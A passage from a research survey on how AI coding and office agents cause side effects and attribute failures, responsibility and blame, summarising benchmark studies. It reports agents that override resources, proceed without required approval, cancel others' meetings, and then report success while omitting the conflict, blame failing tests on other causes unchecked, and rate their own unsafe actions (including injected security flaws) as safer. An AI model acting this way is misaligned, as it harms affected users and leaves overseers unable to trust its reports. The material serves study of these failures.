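| Altered a function's description | Writing code | 2.2% (Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 59.3% (OpenHands, GPT-5) |
| Deleted a file | Managing files | 3.5% (Agno, Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 24.0% (smolagents, GPT-5) |
| Modified an existing file | Running or testing code | 0% (several) | 30.0% (OpenHands, Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
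| Left a new file behind | Running or testing code | 2.5% (Agno, GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 79.0% (Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5) |

A low rate of side effects isn't always a good sign. When running or testing code, Agno with GPT-5 rarely left files behind, but it also failed to do what the task asked in 98% of cases. Claude Code left files behind in most runs and failed in only 0.5%. The program around the model also affected the rate of side effects. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the agent modified an existing file in 2% of these runs in Agno, 11% in smolagents and 30% in OpenHands. Do and colleagues attribute OpenHands' high rate to its file tool, which allows writing even when a job only requires reading.

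Running a program can also change files that the agent never meant to touch. When a program changed files, Do and colleagues checked by hand whether the agent had intended the change. Under the but-for test, a change that happened because the agent ran a program is the agent's effect whether or not the agent intended it, so a count that depends on intention may leave out real side effects.

Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, found much lower rates with a different method. They had four newer models work in business software, some through a terminal and some through a fixed set of tools. Their ordinary scoring checked only that the requested result existed, so they also searched the logs for every request that could change something. On tasks that asked only for information, terminal agents sent unrequested writes in 9 of 465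 cases (1.9%), and agents with fixed tools did so in 2 of 466 (0.4%). In the clearest case, when asked to read an access token for a news feed, three of the four models tried to replace it.

The two sets of rates aren't comparable, because the jobs, the models and the definitions all differ. Neither the log audit nor the file comparison shows whether the agents knew which changes they had caused. The log audit covers the agents' requests and the software's responses, so it can miss changes that a request caused elsewhere. The file comparison covers what changed but may not show which action caused each change.

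One clean run is weak evidence that an agent is safe. In *No Task Fails Every Time*, Khurdi (2026) loaded a fresh database for each of 2,128 runs and compared its contents before and after. One task required the agent to wait for a committee's approval before making a change. Claude Opus 4.6 went ahead without approval in 5 of 32 runs, so a single test would have missed the problem 84% of the time. Khurdi also replayed identical actions on fresh databases and found that only the recorded times differed, which rules out the database's own behaviour as a source of the other differences.

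Other tests compare the agent's result with that of a correct run, so that intended changes don't count against the agent. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) describes 507 business tasks, each with its own correct final database. A program compares the agent's final database with the correct one field by field, which exposes duplicate records and changes to unrelated records. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) uses a rougher check for AppWorld, a set of simulated phone and web apps. The check counts how many rows a run added, changed or removed in each table and compares the totals with those of a correct run. This catches an action the agent carried out twice, but not a wrong value in the right row.

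### Outside a sealed test

A before-and-after comparison uses the starting state as its baseline, the same choice that made agents take the diner's sushi. It works in these tests because each run begins from a fresh copy of the environment that nobody else writes to. Without the agent, the environment would have stayed as it was, so the starting-state and inaction baselines are the same.

In the coding agent's repository, comparing the final state with the starting state would attribute the shorter time limit, the slower query and the missing logs to the agent, although it changed only the time limit. The comparison would also miss any edit that the agent made and a colleague reversed before the final check. If developers trained the agent to keep the number of differences low, it could improve its score by restoring the logs and reverting the colleague's commit.

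Developers could try to build an inaction baseline by running a second copy of the repository with the same clean-up schedule and commits but no agent. This would correctly show that the agent didn't delete the logs. But if the colleague had rewritten the query because of the agent's note, the baseline would wrongly suggest that the agent had no effect on the commit, because it would include a commit that wouldn't have existed without the agent.

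Another option is to compare the changes with a record of what the agent did. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) proposes checking that the changes that occurred match the irreversible actions logged as successful, with the same operations on the same targets. A deletion with no matching entry means that something bypassed the controls. In a shared repository, however, a colleague might have deleted the file, so the log would need to include everyone's actions.

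Testers face the same difficulty when they change the world on purpose. *EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) uses office tasks in which a record, such as the location of a clinic appointment, changes while the agent works. To tell an agent's mistake from a fault in the test, it separately logs when the application changed the record, what reached the agent, what the agent did and what it finally submitted. In one set of 39 runs whose records had been deliberately corrupted, the system caught 25, whereas simple checks of the log caught 4.

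Even a complete and accurate log lists actions, not their effects. If an agent fills a disk and a clean-up job responds by deleting old files early, the deletion will be logged under the clean-up job, even though the files would still be there if the agent had done nothing.

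## Whose change it was in a shared workspace

Coding agents often share a repository with the people who use them. *Benchmarking Coding Agents When Users Touch the Code* (Tan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) analysed records of real coding sessions and found that the user had made changes in 59% of them. An agent that finds an unfamiliar line or a failing test therefore has to work out whether it was the cause. Several studies show how language-model agents handle this, although most measure what the agents did rather than what they took the cause to be.

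### Blaming a failing test on something else

*FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recorded how ten coding agents explained their failing tests. Each of the 73 tasks follows one feature of a real software project through two to ten stages. The agent receives the request for one stage at a time and builds on its own earlier code in a single long session. Nobody tells it whether the earlier stages worked. After each stage, hidden tests check both new and old behaviour. The agent can't see these, but it can run the project's own tests or write new ones.

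The agent's last test run failed in 367 stages. In 321 of these (87.5%), the agent said the failure was unrelated to its change or predated it. It had checked this claim in only 23 of the 321, by first running the same test on the code as it stood at the start of the stage.

That check is counterfactual because it shows whether the test would have failed without the agent's edits. Version control, which stores successive versions of a project's files, lets a coding agent restore the earlier code and run the check far more easily than a robot could rerun the events of a morning.

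The other 298 claims may still have been true. The hidden tests of new behaviour passed in 45.2% of all stages that ended with a failing self-test, not far below the 52.7% for stages that ended with a passing one. Many of the failing self-tests may therefore have been faulty or irrelevant, as the agents said. But a pass on the hidden tests doesn't prove an agent's explanation right, because those tests check the new feature and the failing self-test may have concerned something else. The study measured how often agents attributed a failure to another cause without checking, but not how often they were wrong.

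Three language models labelled the agents' explanations and the evidence behind them. One of the researchers labelled a sample without seeing the models' labels and agreed with the models about the evidence in 41 of 44 cases.

### Which changes to take away

Returning to the starting code has the same weakness as the starting-state baseline of an impact penalty. In a shared repository, it removes other people's changes along with the agent's. Suppose the colleague's new database query takes 40 seconds instead of 8. The test now fails whether the time limit is 5 seconds or 30, so the agent's edit makes no difference. But the query took only 2 seconds when the agent began, so the test passes on the starting code. The agent would wrongly conclude that its edit caused the failure. To get the right answer, it has to remove only its own edit.

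| What happened | Test with everything restored to the start | Test with only the agent's edit removed | Did the edit make a difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new query takes 8 seconds | Passes | Passes | Yes |
| The new query takes 40 seconds | Passes | Fails | No |
| The scheduled job deleted the log | Passes | Fails | No |
| The test was failing all along | Fails | Fails | No |

The third row assumes that restoring everything brings back the deleted log. Version control restores only the files it tracks. If it wasn't tracking the log, the test would fail on the restored code and the agent would reach the right answer by accident.

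An agent checking what it caused has to be careful to remove only its own edits. The common command git stash sets aside every uncommitted change to tracked files, including the user's, so running it in a shared folder may disrupt the user's work. The agent can avoid this by working in a separate copy of the project.

One rerun can also mislead. Suppose a test fails at random in one run out of five, regardless of the code. If it fails with the agent's edit in place, a single rerun without the edit will still pass 80% of the time, making the edit look responsible when it isn't. A test may also fail for one reason before the edit and another after it, so the agent needs to compare the error messages as well as the results.

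The check is least useful for tests of the feature the agent is adding. These tests fail on the starting code because the feature doesn't exist yet. The agent can truthfully say that they failed before its edit, but the edit was supposed to make them pass.

### Predicting the effect beforehand

Agents can also predict the effects of their actions before taking them, and Ge, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *ANTE*, trained coding agents to do this for every action. Before each command, the agent summarizes the situation in one sentence, predicts whether the command's test will pass and whether the command will finish without an error, and states whether it trusts this prediction. Running the command shows whether the prediction was right.

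Training rewards the agent when a prediction it trusts comes true and penalises it when one doesn't. The penalty is q/(1 − q) times the reward, where q is a target accuracy. If q is 0.8, for example, the penalty is four times the reward, so trusting a prediction brings a net reward on average only if it is right more than 80% of the time. Declining to trust a prediction carries a small fixed penalty, which discourages the agent from always declining.

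During reinforcement learning, the accuracy of the predictions rose from 44% to 69%. After the full training, a model with 32 billion parameters could solve 57.2% of real software issues, up from 25.0%. It also beat a model that had similar training without the predictions. In the researchers' illustration, an agent has to fix a failing date-parsing test. It predicts that changing the parser's output would fix this test but break the functions that use the parser, so it adds a default value instead, and all 242 tests pass.

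As with any predictive model, an agent can correctly predict a test result without correctly identifying its cause. To judge whether its edit caused the result, the agent would also need to predict what the test would do without the edit. The difference between the two predictions is the effect it expects its edit to have.

### Earlier failures of the agent's own making

An agent may have caused a failure that existed before its latest edit. In one of Wang and colleagues' tasks, each stage after the first starts from code that already contains the agent's earlier work. If a test fails on that starting code, the current stage's edits didn't cause the failure, but the agent's edits from an earlier stage may have.

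In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment that identifies failures caused by an agent's own code. They took 100 sequences of three successive tasks from the histories of 50 Python projects. Agents did each later task twice, once starting from the developers' solutions to the earlier tasks and once from their own. The researchers had confirmed that the developers' solutions passed the tests of all the earlier tasks at every step, apart from tests that a later change had deliberately made obsolete. If one of those earlier tests fails on the agent's version, the agent's code must have caused the failure.

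Two-thirds of the agent-built starting points already failed earlier tests. Agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer of the later tasks when they started from their own code instead of the developers' code, and 14.0 points fewer when all the earlier tests had to pass too. But where the agent's code passed every earlier test and hadn't already solved the next task, agents did about as well as on the developers' code. The main problem was therefore uncorrected mistakes, not code that was hard to build on. The tests were hidden, so the agents couldn't have found these mistakes just by running the tests they had.

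Agents seldom find such mistakes by other means. Wang and colleagues found that in 94.9% of the stages that followed a failed stage, the agent never noticed the earlier error. Agents noticed it in only 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of those. The tests of new behaviour passed in 70.2% of stages after a success but in 22.6% after a failure. The gap was almost as large, 72.6% against 29.0%, when the researchers compared agents on the same stage of the same task, which controls for task difficulty.

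Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, also took away the agent's memory. They gave ten agents chains of 20 requests, starting each request in a fresh conversation with the code left from the previous one. On average, the agents completed 51% of the chains. A language model sorted the failures by cause, and 1,251 of them involved an edit that broke a previously passing test. In 1,111 of these (89%), the test belonged to an earlier request in the same chain, so the agent had broken its own work from a conversation it could no longer read.

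In one case, GPT-5.6 had to change some decorators, which are pieces of Python code that modify a function. It searched the project's history for behaviour it should preserve, found that the latest commit had only just added the decorators, concluded that there was nothing to preserve, and redesigned them. That commit was its own work on the previous request, and two of that request's tests then failed. Recognising the commit as its own might not have prevented this, because the agent also needed to know that someone had asked for the behaviour it was about to remove.

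Lost memory can't be the main reason agents miss their earlier mistakes, since Wang and colleagues' agents missed nearly all of them within a single session. When Cuadron and Gupta opened a new conversation on the same code after a mistake, instead of continuing the old one, the failure rate on the next request changed by at most 4.1 points for the three models they tested.

### Edits by a user during the task

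Tan and colleagues tested nine models on 200 real software issues to see how agents respond to other people's changes. When an agent reached the relevant code, a program inserted a plausible but wrong edit, averaging about seven lines, and a simulated user announced it. The program tried to insert the same edit up to three times, and by the third time the user was insisting that the agent stop rewriting it. The share of issues solved fell by an average of 7.7 percentage points, with losses ranging from 1.3 points for GPT-5.5 to 16.5 for Qwen3-Coder-480B.

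The researchers then examined 526 failed runs on issues that the models had solved without the edits. In 63.3% of these runs, the user's conflicting code was still active at the end. The user had told the agents about the edit and defended it, so they may have noticed the code and kept it out of deference.

A smaller test with four models is better evidence about whether agents detect changes, because the program changed the code without sending a message. Success rates fell by 1.0 to 9.5 points. Three of the four models did slightly worse when the program also sent the message. But an agent could have noticed the silent change and misjudged it, and the researchers ran each condition only once. The interruption alone did little harm, since the average success rate of seven models changed by only 0.1 points when the program inserted part of a correct fix instead.

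In one run, Claude Opus 4.8 mistook the user's messages for a prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text an agent reads. It checked the line it planned to fix, saw that it hadn't changed, and concluded that the user's claim to have edited the code was false. It then wrote a correct fix but left the user's code in place. The final file contained the fix followed by three copies of the user's edit, which cancelled the fix.

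GPT-5.5 did better at working out whose change it was. It suspected that the folder contained someone else's edits, compared the files with the last commit and found the user's addition. It then deliberately built around this addition, which was wrong, and the run failed. Knowing who had made the change didn't help the agent decide whether to keep it.

In a third run, GLM 5.1 itself added the argument that the buggy function call needed. The simulated user later claimed to have made that change. The agent answered "The change has been made" and went on to the tests, so it is unclear whether it still knew that the change was its own. The scoring did not depend on this. A direct test of attribution would use the same edit in every run and vary only whether the agent or the user had made it. An agent that kept track of who made the edit could undo its own freely but ask before undoing the user's.

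### Actions that changed nothing

Agents can also believe that they caused a change that never happened. *MIRAGE-Bench* includes situations in which an action didn't have its expected effect. It freezes the record of a task just after such an action and prompts a model for the next step.

In one example, an agent has to send new passwords to two colleagues. After writing to Mike Chen, it tries to open a conversation with Mark Johnson, but its command is malformed and the conversation with Mike stays open. The agent assumes that the switch worked, although the screen shows that it didn't, and sends Mark's password to Mike.

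The rate of such errors ranged from 20.5% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 56.4% for two Llama models. The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, so the figures don't describe current agents. The figures also depend on the judgement of another language model, which matched human scores in about 76% of 160 sampled cases.

Recording a failure accurately doesn't always stop an agent from repeating it. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured how likely small language models were to repeat a command after reading that it had failed. Among four possible commands, the probability of choosing the failed one rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it. About 83% of the effect came from having the command's text in the record, regardless of the recorded result. Replacing the exact command with a description of the failure removed 76% of the effect. The largest model tested had 1.7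 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the much larger models that usually run coding agents. For small models, the result suggests that a log of the agent's own actions should describe failed commands without reproducing them.

### Taking a resource from another task

Changes to a shared machine can do more damage than changes to a file. Xie, Li and colleagues (2026) built *CLASHBench*, a set of 268 cases in which another task is already running when the agent starts and holds something the agent needs, such as a graphics processor, a file lock or a meeting room. They tested 17 models in three harnesses. One program checked whether the agent had finished its task, and another checked whether the earlier task was still working.

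In 44.5% of runs, the agent finished its task and the earlier task had stopped working. GPT-5.5, for instance, had to start a training job on a processor that another program was using. It shut that program down, started the job and reported only that training was running. When Qwen3.8-Max had to book a room for eight people, it cancelled another team's regular meeting to get one.

Ignorance of the conflict doesn't explain most of this damage. A language model that read the full transcripts found that agents explicitly recognised the conflict in 64.7% of runs. They deliberately interfered with the other task in 68.5% of those runs, compared with 36.1% of the rest. When agents interfered and also told the user about the conflict, they acted without waiting for permission in 97.9% of runs.

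Xie and colleagues also read the final replies from runs in which the agent deliberately interfered, finished its own task and broke the other one. In 31.9% of these runs, the agent reported success without mentioning the conflict or what it had done about it. That figure combines runs under three sets of instructions, and the rate under the ordinary ones was 32.1%. These omissions are poor evidence that the agents didn't know what they had caused, because agents explicitly recognised the conflict in 77.7% of the runs with deliberate interference.

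Some agents may have been wrong about whether anyone was still using the resource. Git, a widely used version control program, creates a lock file while it works so that two processes don't change the same records at once. A process that crashes can leave its lock behind. In one run, the agent deleted a lock as if it were left over, but a running process still held it. A lock file looks the same whether or not it is still in use, so the agent has to look for the process that created it.

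These cases are a stress test, because every run contains a conflict and nobody is available to answer questions. The 44.5% figure measures outcomes, so it can also include runs in which the earlier task stopped working even though the agent never deliberately interfered with it.

### Instructions, version control and logs

One way to reduce such damage is to tell agents how to treat other people's changes. In 2025, OpenAI's public repository for its Codex coding agent included instructions not to revert changes others had made unless the user asked, and to stop and ask if the agent noticed unexpected changes that it "didn't make".

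An instruction like this governs only what an agent does after it has worked out which changes are its own. A similar instruction had a limited effect in tests by Xie and colleagues, who added a sentence saying that the machine was shared and asking the agent not to affect existing work. Deliberate interference fell by 6.9 percentage points to 49.9%, and successful takeovers fell by 5.9 points to 38.2%. The added sentence changed what some agents did about a conflict, but agents recognised the conflict only 1.2 points more often.

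A rule against reverting other people's work can also keep an agent from solving its task. In Tan and colleagues' tests, the agent usually had to remove or override the user's edit to solve the issue. The natural step would have been to ask the user, but the simulated user believed the edit was right, so the agent would have needed evidence, such as a test that failed with the edit and passed without it.

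Developers who want to know what an agent changed can ask it, look at the version history or read the logs. In the case of the lowered time limit, these sources provide different kinds of information.

| Source | Who lowered the limit? | What deleted the log file? | Did the lower limit break the test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own answer | Reliable only if the agent can still read its record of the edit | A guess, unless it looked into the deletion | A guess, unless it ran a check |
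| Version control | The account that committed the edit | No answer if the file was untracked | No answer without a rerun |
| Logs of every agent and job | The agent | The scheduled job | No answer without a rerun |
| Rerunning the test without the edit | No answer | No answer | Yes or no |

Asking an agent whether it made a change is the easiest way to find out, but also the least reliable. An agent in a fresh conversation has no record of its earlier work, and some models denied having done their own work when researchers showed them transcripts of it. An agent also can't reliably say whether it broke something if it can't tell that the thing is broken. When Cuadron and Gupta asked models whether a finished piece of code was correct, the models were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

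Version control provides firmer evidence, but it identifies only the account that made a commit, so it can't distinguish the agent from the colleague if both commit under the same name. It also omits changes to running processes and most databases, and any edit that someone made and undid between commits. Separate accounts and frequent small commits would solve part of this, and a log for each agent would cover commands that leave no trace in the project's files.

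A developer can also search the history for the first commit at which a test fails. Each run halves the range, so searching a thousand commits takes about ten runs. But when a failure needs two changes, the search finds only the later one. In the slow-query version, it ends at the colleague's query if the agent committed its lower limit first, and at the agent's limit if the colleague committed first.

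The most reliable approach combines these sources. The agent can find its edits in its log, use version control to remove only those edits in a separate copy, and rerun the test there to see whether they made a difference. It can then restore its edits, remove the colleague's, and run the test again to check the colleague's part. In the slow-query version, the test passes both times, so each change was necessary for the failure.

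An agent can sometimes repair its mistakes with much less information. In another experiment, Cuadron and Gupta told five models only that their work had failed a check, and the models repaired between 29% and 45% of their mistakes in one attempt. Naming the failing test helped more, about as much as repeating the bare message three times. When the researchers told two models that correct work had failed, about 98% of the repair attempts left the code working.

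## Responsibility and blame for an outcome

In the slow-query version of the coding agent's story, the agent's edit and the colleague's commit both caused the failure. This doesn't settle how responsible each party was or whether either was to blame. An action either caused an outcome or it didn't, but responsibility can come in degrees, and blame also depends on what each party knew or should have known.

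### Degrees of responsibility

An influential measure comes from Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*. If an action was not a cause of an outcome, its degree of responsibility is 0. If it was a cause, the degree is

1/(k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to be different before changing this action would have changed the outcome.

Suppose Mr B beats Mr G by 11 votes to 0. No voter could have changed the result alone. But if five of the others had voted for Mr G, the count would have been 6–5, and any one of the remaining six could have changed it. So k, the number of other votes that must change first, is 5, and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the actual vote is 6–5, each of Mr B's voters could have changed the result alone. Then k is 0, and Halpern (2014) works out in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* that each of the six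 has a degree of 1. The five who voted for Mr G have a degree of 0.

These degrees are not shares of a fixed total. They add up to 11/6 in the first election and 6 in the second. Likewise, the coding agent and its colleague each have a degree of 1 for the failed test.

The measure also depends on how many other actions would have been enough to cause the outcome. In the earlier example, agents A and B both try to delete a file, and A alone causes the deletion because its command arrives first. A's degree of responsibility is still only 1/2, because the deletion would have depended on A's command only if B had sent none. If ten agents review a risky command and all approve it, each has a degree of 1/10 when one approval was enough, and a degree of 1 when all ten were needed. Extra reviewers therefore lower each agent's responsibility only when a command gets more approvals than it needs.

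### Blame and what the agent knew

Chockler and Halpern define an agent's degree of blame as its expected degree of responsibility, given what it believed before it acted. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner. One rifle holds live bullets and the other nine hold blanks, and no one knows which rifle is live. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. But each had a one in ten chance of holding the live rifle, so each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

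They also describe a doctor who prescribes a drug that kills a patient with high blood pressure. The doctor may be fully responsible for the death, but perhaps not to blame if the doctor did not know the drug was dangerous for such patients. In legal arguments, what the doctor should have known may matter more than what the doctor knew.

The same calculation works for the coding agent, here with invented numbers. Suppose that when the agent lowered the limit, it thought there was a 5% chance that the test's query would take between 5 and 30 seconds. Its degree of blame is then 0.05, although its degree of responsibility turned out to be 1. If it could easily have read a log that would have justified an estimate of 40%, its degree of blame is 0.4 when judged by what it should have known.

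An agent needs to know what happened to work out its responsibility, but not its blame. Each marksman can work out that his blame is 1/10 without learning whose rifle was loaded. Similarly, an agent could judge its blame correctly without knowing whether it caused the harm.

Neither measure accounts for the agent's intentions or what else the agent could have done. Chockler and Halpern write that President Truman was partly responsible and to blame for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but that judging his decision morally would also require considering the alternatives and their possible outcomes.

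### Teams that act over time

*Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* applies these ideas to teams whose members act repeatedly. It starts from a version of Chockler and Halpern's measure that gives an agent a degree of responsibility of m/k. The denominator k is the number of actions that would have to change to avoid the outcome, and m is how many of those are the agent's own and count as part of the cause. If the outcome has several causes, the agent gets the highest m/k among them.

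An agent could lower its degree of responsibility by adopting a policy of retrying harmful actions. The agent described earlier, which deletes a file but would otherwise have deleted it at the next step, has a degree of only 1/2, because two actions would have to change and only the first counts as part of the cause. An agent that would have tried only once has a degree of 1. The paper avoids this problem by leaving the agent's own backup actions out of k, which gives both agents a degree of 1.

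This remedy doesn't cover backup by other agents. If a second agent had been ready to delete the file, its action would still count towards k, and the first agent's degree of responsibility would be 1/2. An agent could therefore lower its degree of responsibility by arranging for another agent to act if its own attempt failed.

The paper also argues against using only the highest value, because this ignores how many causes an agent took part in, and proposes a weighted average over all of them. In a five-round card game that ended in a draw, one agent could have won for its team by playing any of three other cards in the first round, and its teammate could have done so by playing either of two. Methods that counted these alternatives shifted responsibility towards the agent that had more of them.

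All of this assumes someone knows the agents' policies and the hidden facts of the run. When chance is involved, causal models that fit the same probabilities can assign different degrees of responsibility for the same event. This would happen with the two buildings whose alarms sound half the time.

### Difference rewards

When a team of reinforcement learners shares a single reward, each agent's learning signal includes the effects of everything its teammates did. A difference reward removes much of this by comparing the team's result with what it would have been without one agent's action:

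Dᵢ = G(a) − G(a, with agent i's action replaced by a default).

An agent's difference reward is the team's reward minus the reward the team would have received if that agent had taken a default action, often doing nothing, and everyone else had acted the same. The agent's action doesn't affect the subtracted reward, so any action that raises the agent's difference reward also raises the team's reward.

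A difference reward is a quantitative but-for test, and it has the same problem with overdetermination. Suppose a team of coding agents earns one point for each bug it fixes. The table compares the difference reward with the Shapley formula from the section on credit, applied to agents instead of single actions.

| How the team fixed the bug | Difference reward per agent | Shapley credit per agent | Degree of responsibility per agent |
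|---|---|---|---|
| One agent fixed it alone | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two agents each made a change that was enough | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Two agents made changes that were both needed | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

The zero is useful for learning, because either agent could have worked on something else without making the team worse off. But it doesn't mean that neither agent helped fix the bug, and if both left the bug alone in response, nobody would fix it.

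The calculation also holds the teammates' actions fixed, so an agent gets the full point for fixing a bug even if a teammate would have fixed it an hour later. Working out what the team would have earned without the action requires a simulator or a learned model, as computing an impact penalty does.

### Blaming the agent or the circumstances

Language models can also judge who was at fault. In psychology, actor-observer asymmetry is the tendency to explain one's own failures by circumstances and other people's by their character. *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines whether language models show the same pattern.

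GPT-5.1 wrote 200 records of failures, each with two plausible explanations. In one record, an agent asked to "clean up the code" removes unused imports and functions. The cause could have been the vague request or the agent's failure to ask what it meant. The agent was working for a human user in half the records and with another agent in the other half. Each tested model read every record twice, once with a prompt saying it had done the work itself and once as a reviewer of another agent's work. Both times it had to choose between a fault in the agent and an outside cause.

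The table shows how many verdicts out of 100 changed with the model's role. "Lenient as actor" means that the model blamed outside causes when it was the actor but blamed the agent when it was the reviewer.

| Model | Human partner: lenient as actor | Human partner: reverse | Agent partner: lenient as actor | Agent partner: reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 5 | 1 | 23 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 22 | 1 | 23 | 10 |
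| GPT-5-mini | 17 | 1 | 23 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 13 | 2 | 31 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 29 | 4 | 29 | 3 |
| QwQ-32B | 18 | 3 | 25 | 4 |

Every model was lenient more often when it was the actor. Inconsistency alone would have changed the verdicts about equally often in each direction.

Li and colleagues attribute GPT-5.1's low figure of 5% to its greater capability. But with human partners, GPT-5.1 blamed the agent in both roles in 94 of the 100 cases, so its role could make little difference. With agent partners, it did so in only 42 cases, and its rate of leniency was the same as that of GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. The low figure is therefore probably due more to a habit of siding with human users than to impartial judgement.

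Nobody can say which role gave the right answer in an ambiguous case, so Li and colleagues also built a test with known causes. In it, a program searches for evidence, and a language model then uses that evidence to answer a financial question or write a database query. If necessary evidence is missing, the cause is outside the answering model. The answering model is at fault if it had sufficient evidence but its answer is wrong. A third label covers correct answers.

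Even without an assigned role, three models chose the right label for only 44% to 53% of the financial questions. When they judged each case in both roles, they were lenient as the actor in 14% to 25% of the financial cases and 10% to 24% of the database cases. However, the prompts instructed the actor to be defensive and the reviewer to be critical, so these rates can't show how much bias the roles alone would cause.

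Training reduced the problem. Li and colleagues taught Qwen3-4B to write down its role's first reaction, check it against the evidence and settle on a verdict, rewarding it for correct labels. Its accuracy on the financial questions rose from 51% to 71%, and its leniency as the actor was 5%. On the database queries, accuracy rose from 33% to 61%. But about 65% of the answers in that test set were correct, so if the score counts every case equally, a model that labelled every answer "correct" would have done slightly better.

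### Rating one's own actions

A model that correctly identifies its own action may still underestimate how bad the action was. *Self-Attribution Bias* tested whether models rate an action as safer or more correct when it appears as their own. Despite the name, this bias concerns how models evaluate an action, not whether they caused something.

The researchers tested ten models on writing code and using tools. In the baseline condition, an action appeared in a new conversation, inside the user's message. In a second, it appeared in the model's earlier reply, and the user then asked for a rating. In a third, the model acted and rated the action in a single reply. The researchers separately varied whether the model had really produced the action.

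When GPT-5 rated its own software patches in a new conversation, a working patch had a 99% chance of getting a higher rating than a failing one. This chance fell to 92% when the patch appeared in its earlier reply, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the patch in one reply. The drop occurred mostly because GPT-5 rated failing patches higher.

The effect could be much larger when an action was dangerous. In one setting, a model followed instructions hidden in the code and wrote a patch with a security flaw. It was five times as likely to approve the patch when the patch was presented as its own. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but at 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Letting a model reason more did not consistently reduce the effect.

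Telling a model that it had written a patch usually changed its average rating by less than half a point out of ten. Where the patch appeared and which model had actually written it mattered more. When the researchers put another model's patch into the earlier reply, the bias often disappeared. This suggests that models recognise their own work, perhaps because they assign their own text a high probability, but the study didn't establish how.

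The same paper found that the bias can appear even when models didn't produce the actions themselves, as in its computer-use scenarios. An earlier paper, *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, similarly reported that models rated clicking a phishing link as 20% less risky after the test had forced them to click it.

A developer who tests a self-reviewing agent on prewritten examples may therefore overestimate how well it will judge its own work. Moving the action into a new conversation avoids most of the problem. The same model rates the same patch lower there, which shows that it can often recognise the fault.

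The weak effect of stated authorship seems to conflict with the actor-observer results, where assigning a role in the prompt changed many verdicts. Differences between the tests could explain this. Li and colleagues chose cases that could reasonably go either way and forced a choice between two answers, so a slight leaning could reverse a verdict, whereas on a ten-point scale it might move a rating by only a fraction of a point. Their role prompts may also have suggested both who had done the work and how a reviewer should behave.

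### Asking every member of a team

Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues (2026), in *POIROT*, found that asking the members of a failed team who was at fault can work well, provided the agents answer separately. This might seem surprising if models go easy on themselves.

In this method, a language model first lists every component that could have caused the failure, including people and equipment. Each agent then reviews its own part in the work, notes anything suspicious about the others and votes in private. A program counts the votes. In longer versions, the agents read one another's assessments before voting, and in some they then question one another. For comparison, a single outside judge running on the same model reads the whole log.

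The researchers used three sets of failures. Who&When, an existing benchmark, contains failures that occurred naturally in small teams and were labelled by human experts. The researchers planted the faults in the other two sets, which come from a simulated rehabilitation clinic with up to five faults at once and a trading system with twelve agents and one fault per session. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each method identified exactly the right components.

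| Test | Model | Outside judge | Agents voting separately | After reading one another's assessments | After questioning one another |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 30.6 | 55.4 | 57.9 | 57.9 |
| Who&When | GPT-OSS 120B | 40.5 | 47.9 | 49.6 | 53.7 |
| Who&When | GPT-OSS 20B | 36.4 | 49.6 | 46.3 | 50.4 |
| Clinic | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 17.3 | 63.3 | 58.0 | 42.0 |
| Clinic | GPT-OSS 120B | 32.0 | 46.7 | 44.7 | 29.3 |
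| Clinic | GPT-OSS 20B | 12.7 | 30.7 | 32.0 | 18.7 |
| Trading | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 53.9 | 85.3 | 36.3 | 66.7 |
| Trading | GPT-OSS 120B | 33.3 | 83.3 | 34.3 | 48.0 |
| Trading | GPT-OSS 20B | 40.2 | 66.7 | 53.9 | 50.0 |

Agents voting separately beat the outside judge in all nine comparisons, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. Reading one another's assessments made a significant difference only in the trading system, where it lowered accuracy for every model.

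In the trading sessions, a data feed reported company results from after the simulated date. This was harmless, but many agents mentioned it in their assessments. When they voted separately, they usually named the component they considered most at fault, which was almost always the one with the planted fault. After reading one another's assessments, many kept the culprit in their vote but added the analyst who had used the odd data, and that analyst received at least as many votes as the culprit. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues conclude that the agents had switched from looking for the cause of the failure to looking for what seemed abnormal.

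The comparison with the outside judge is not entirely fair. Separate voting used roughly 5 to 23 times as many tokens in the two tests with planted faults. The program that counted the votes also used the true number of faults to decide how many components to mark, whereas the judge apparently had to work out the number itself. The researchers didn't compare the team with an equally large panel of outside judges, so the advantage might come from combining several opinions rather than from each agent's knowledge of its own work.

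Giving extra weight to agents that accused themselves changed none of the results. The theory was that an agent has direct access to its own part in the outcome, but the weights were too weak to test this well.

These results are compatible with self-attribution bias. Eleven agents in a team of twelve can outvote one that excuses itself, but in a team of two, a single lenient judgement could decide the outcome.

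### Credit and blame in pairs

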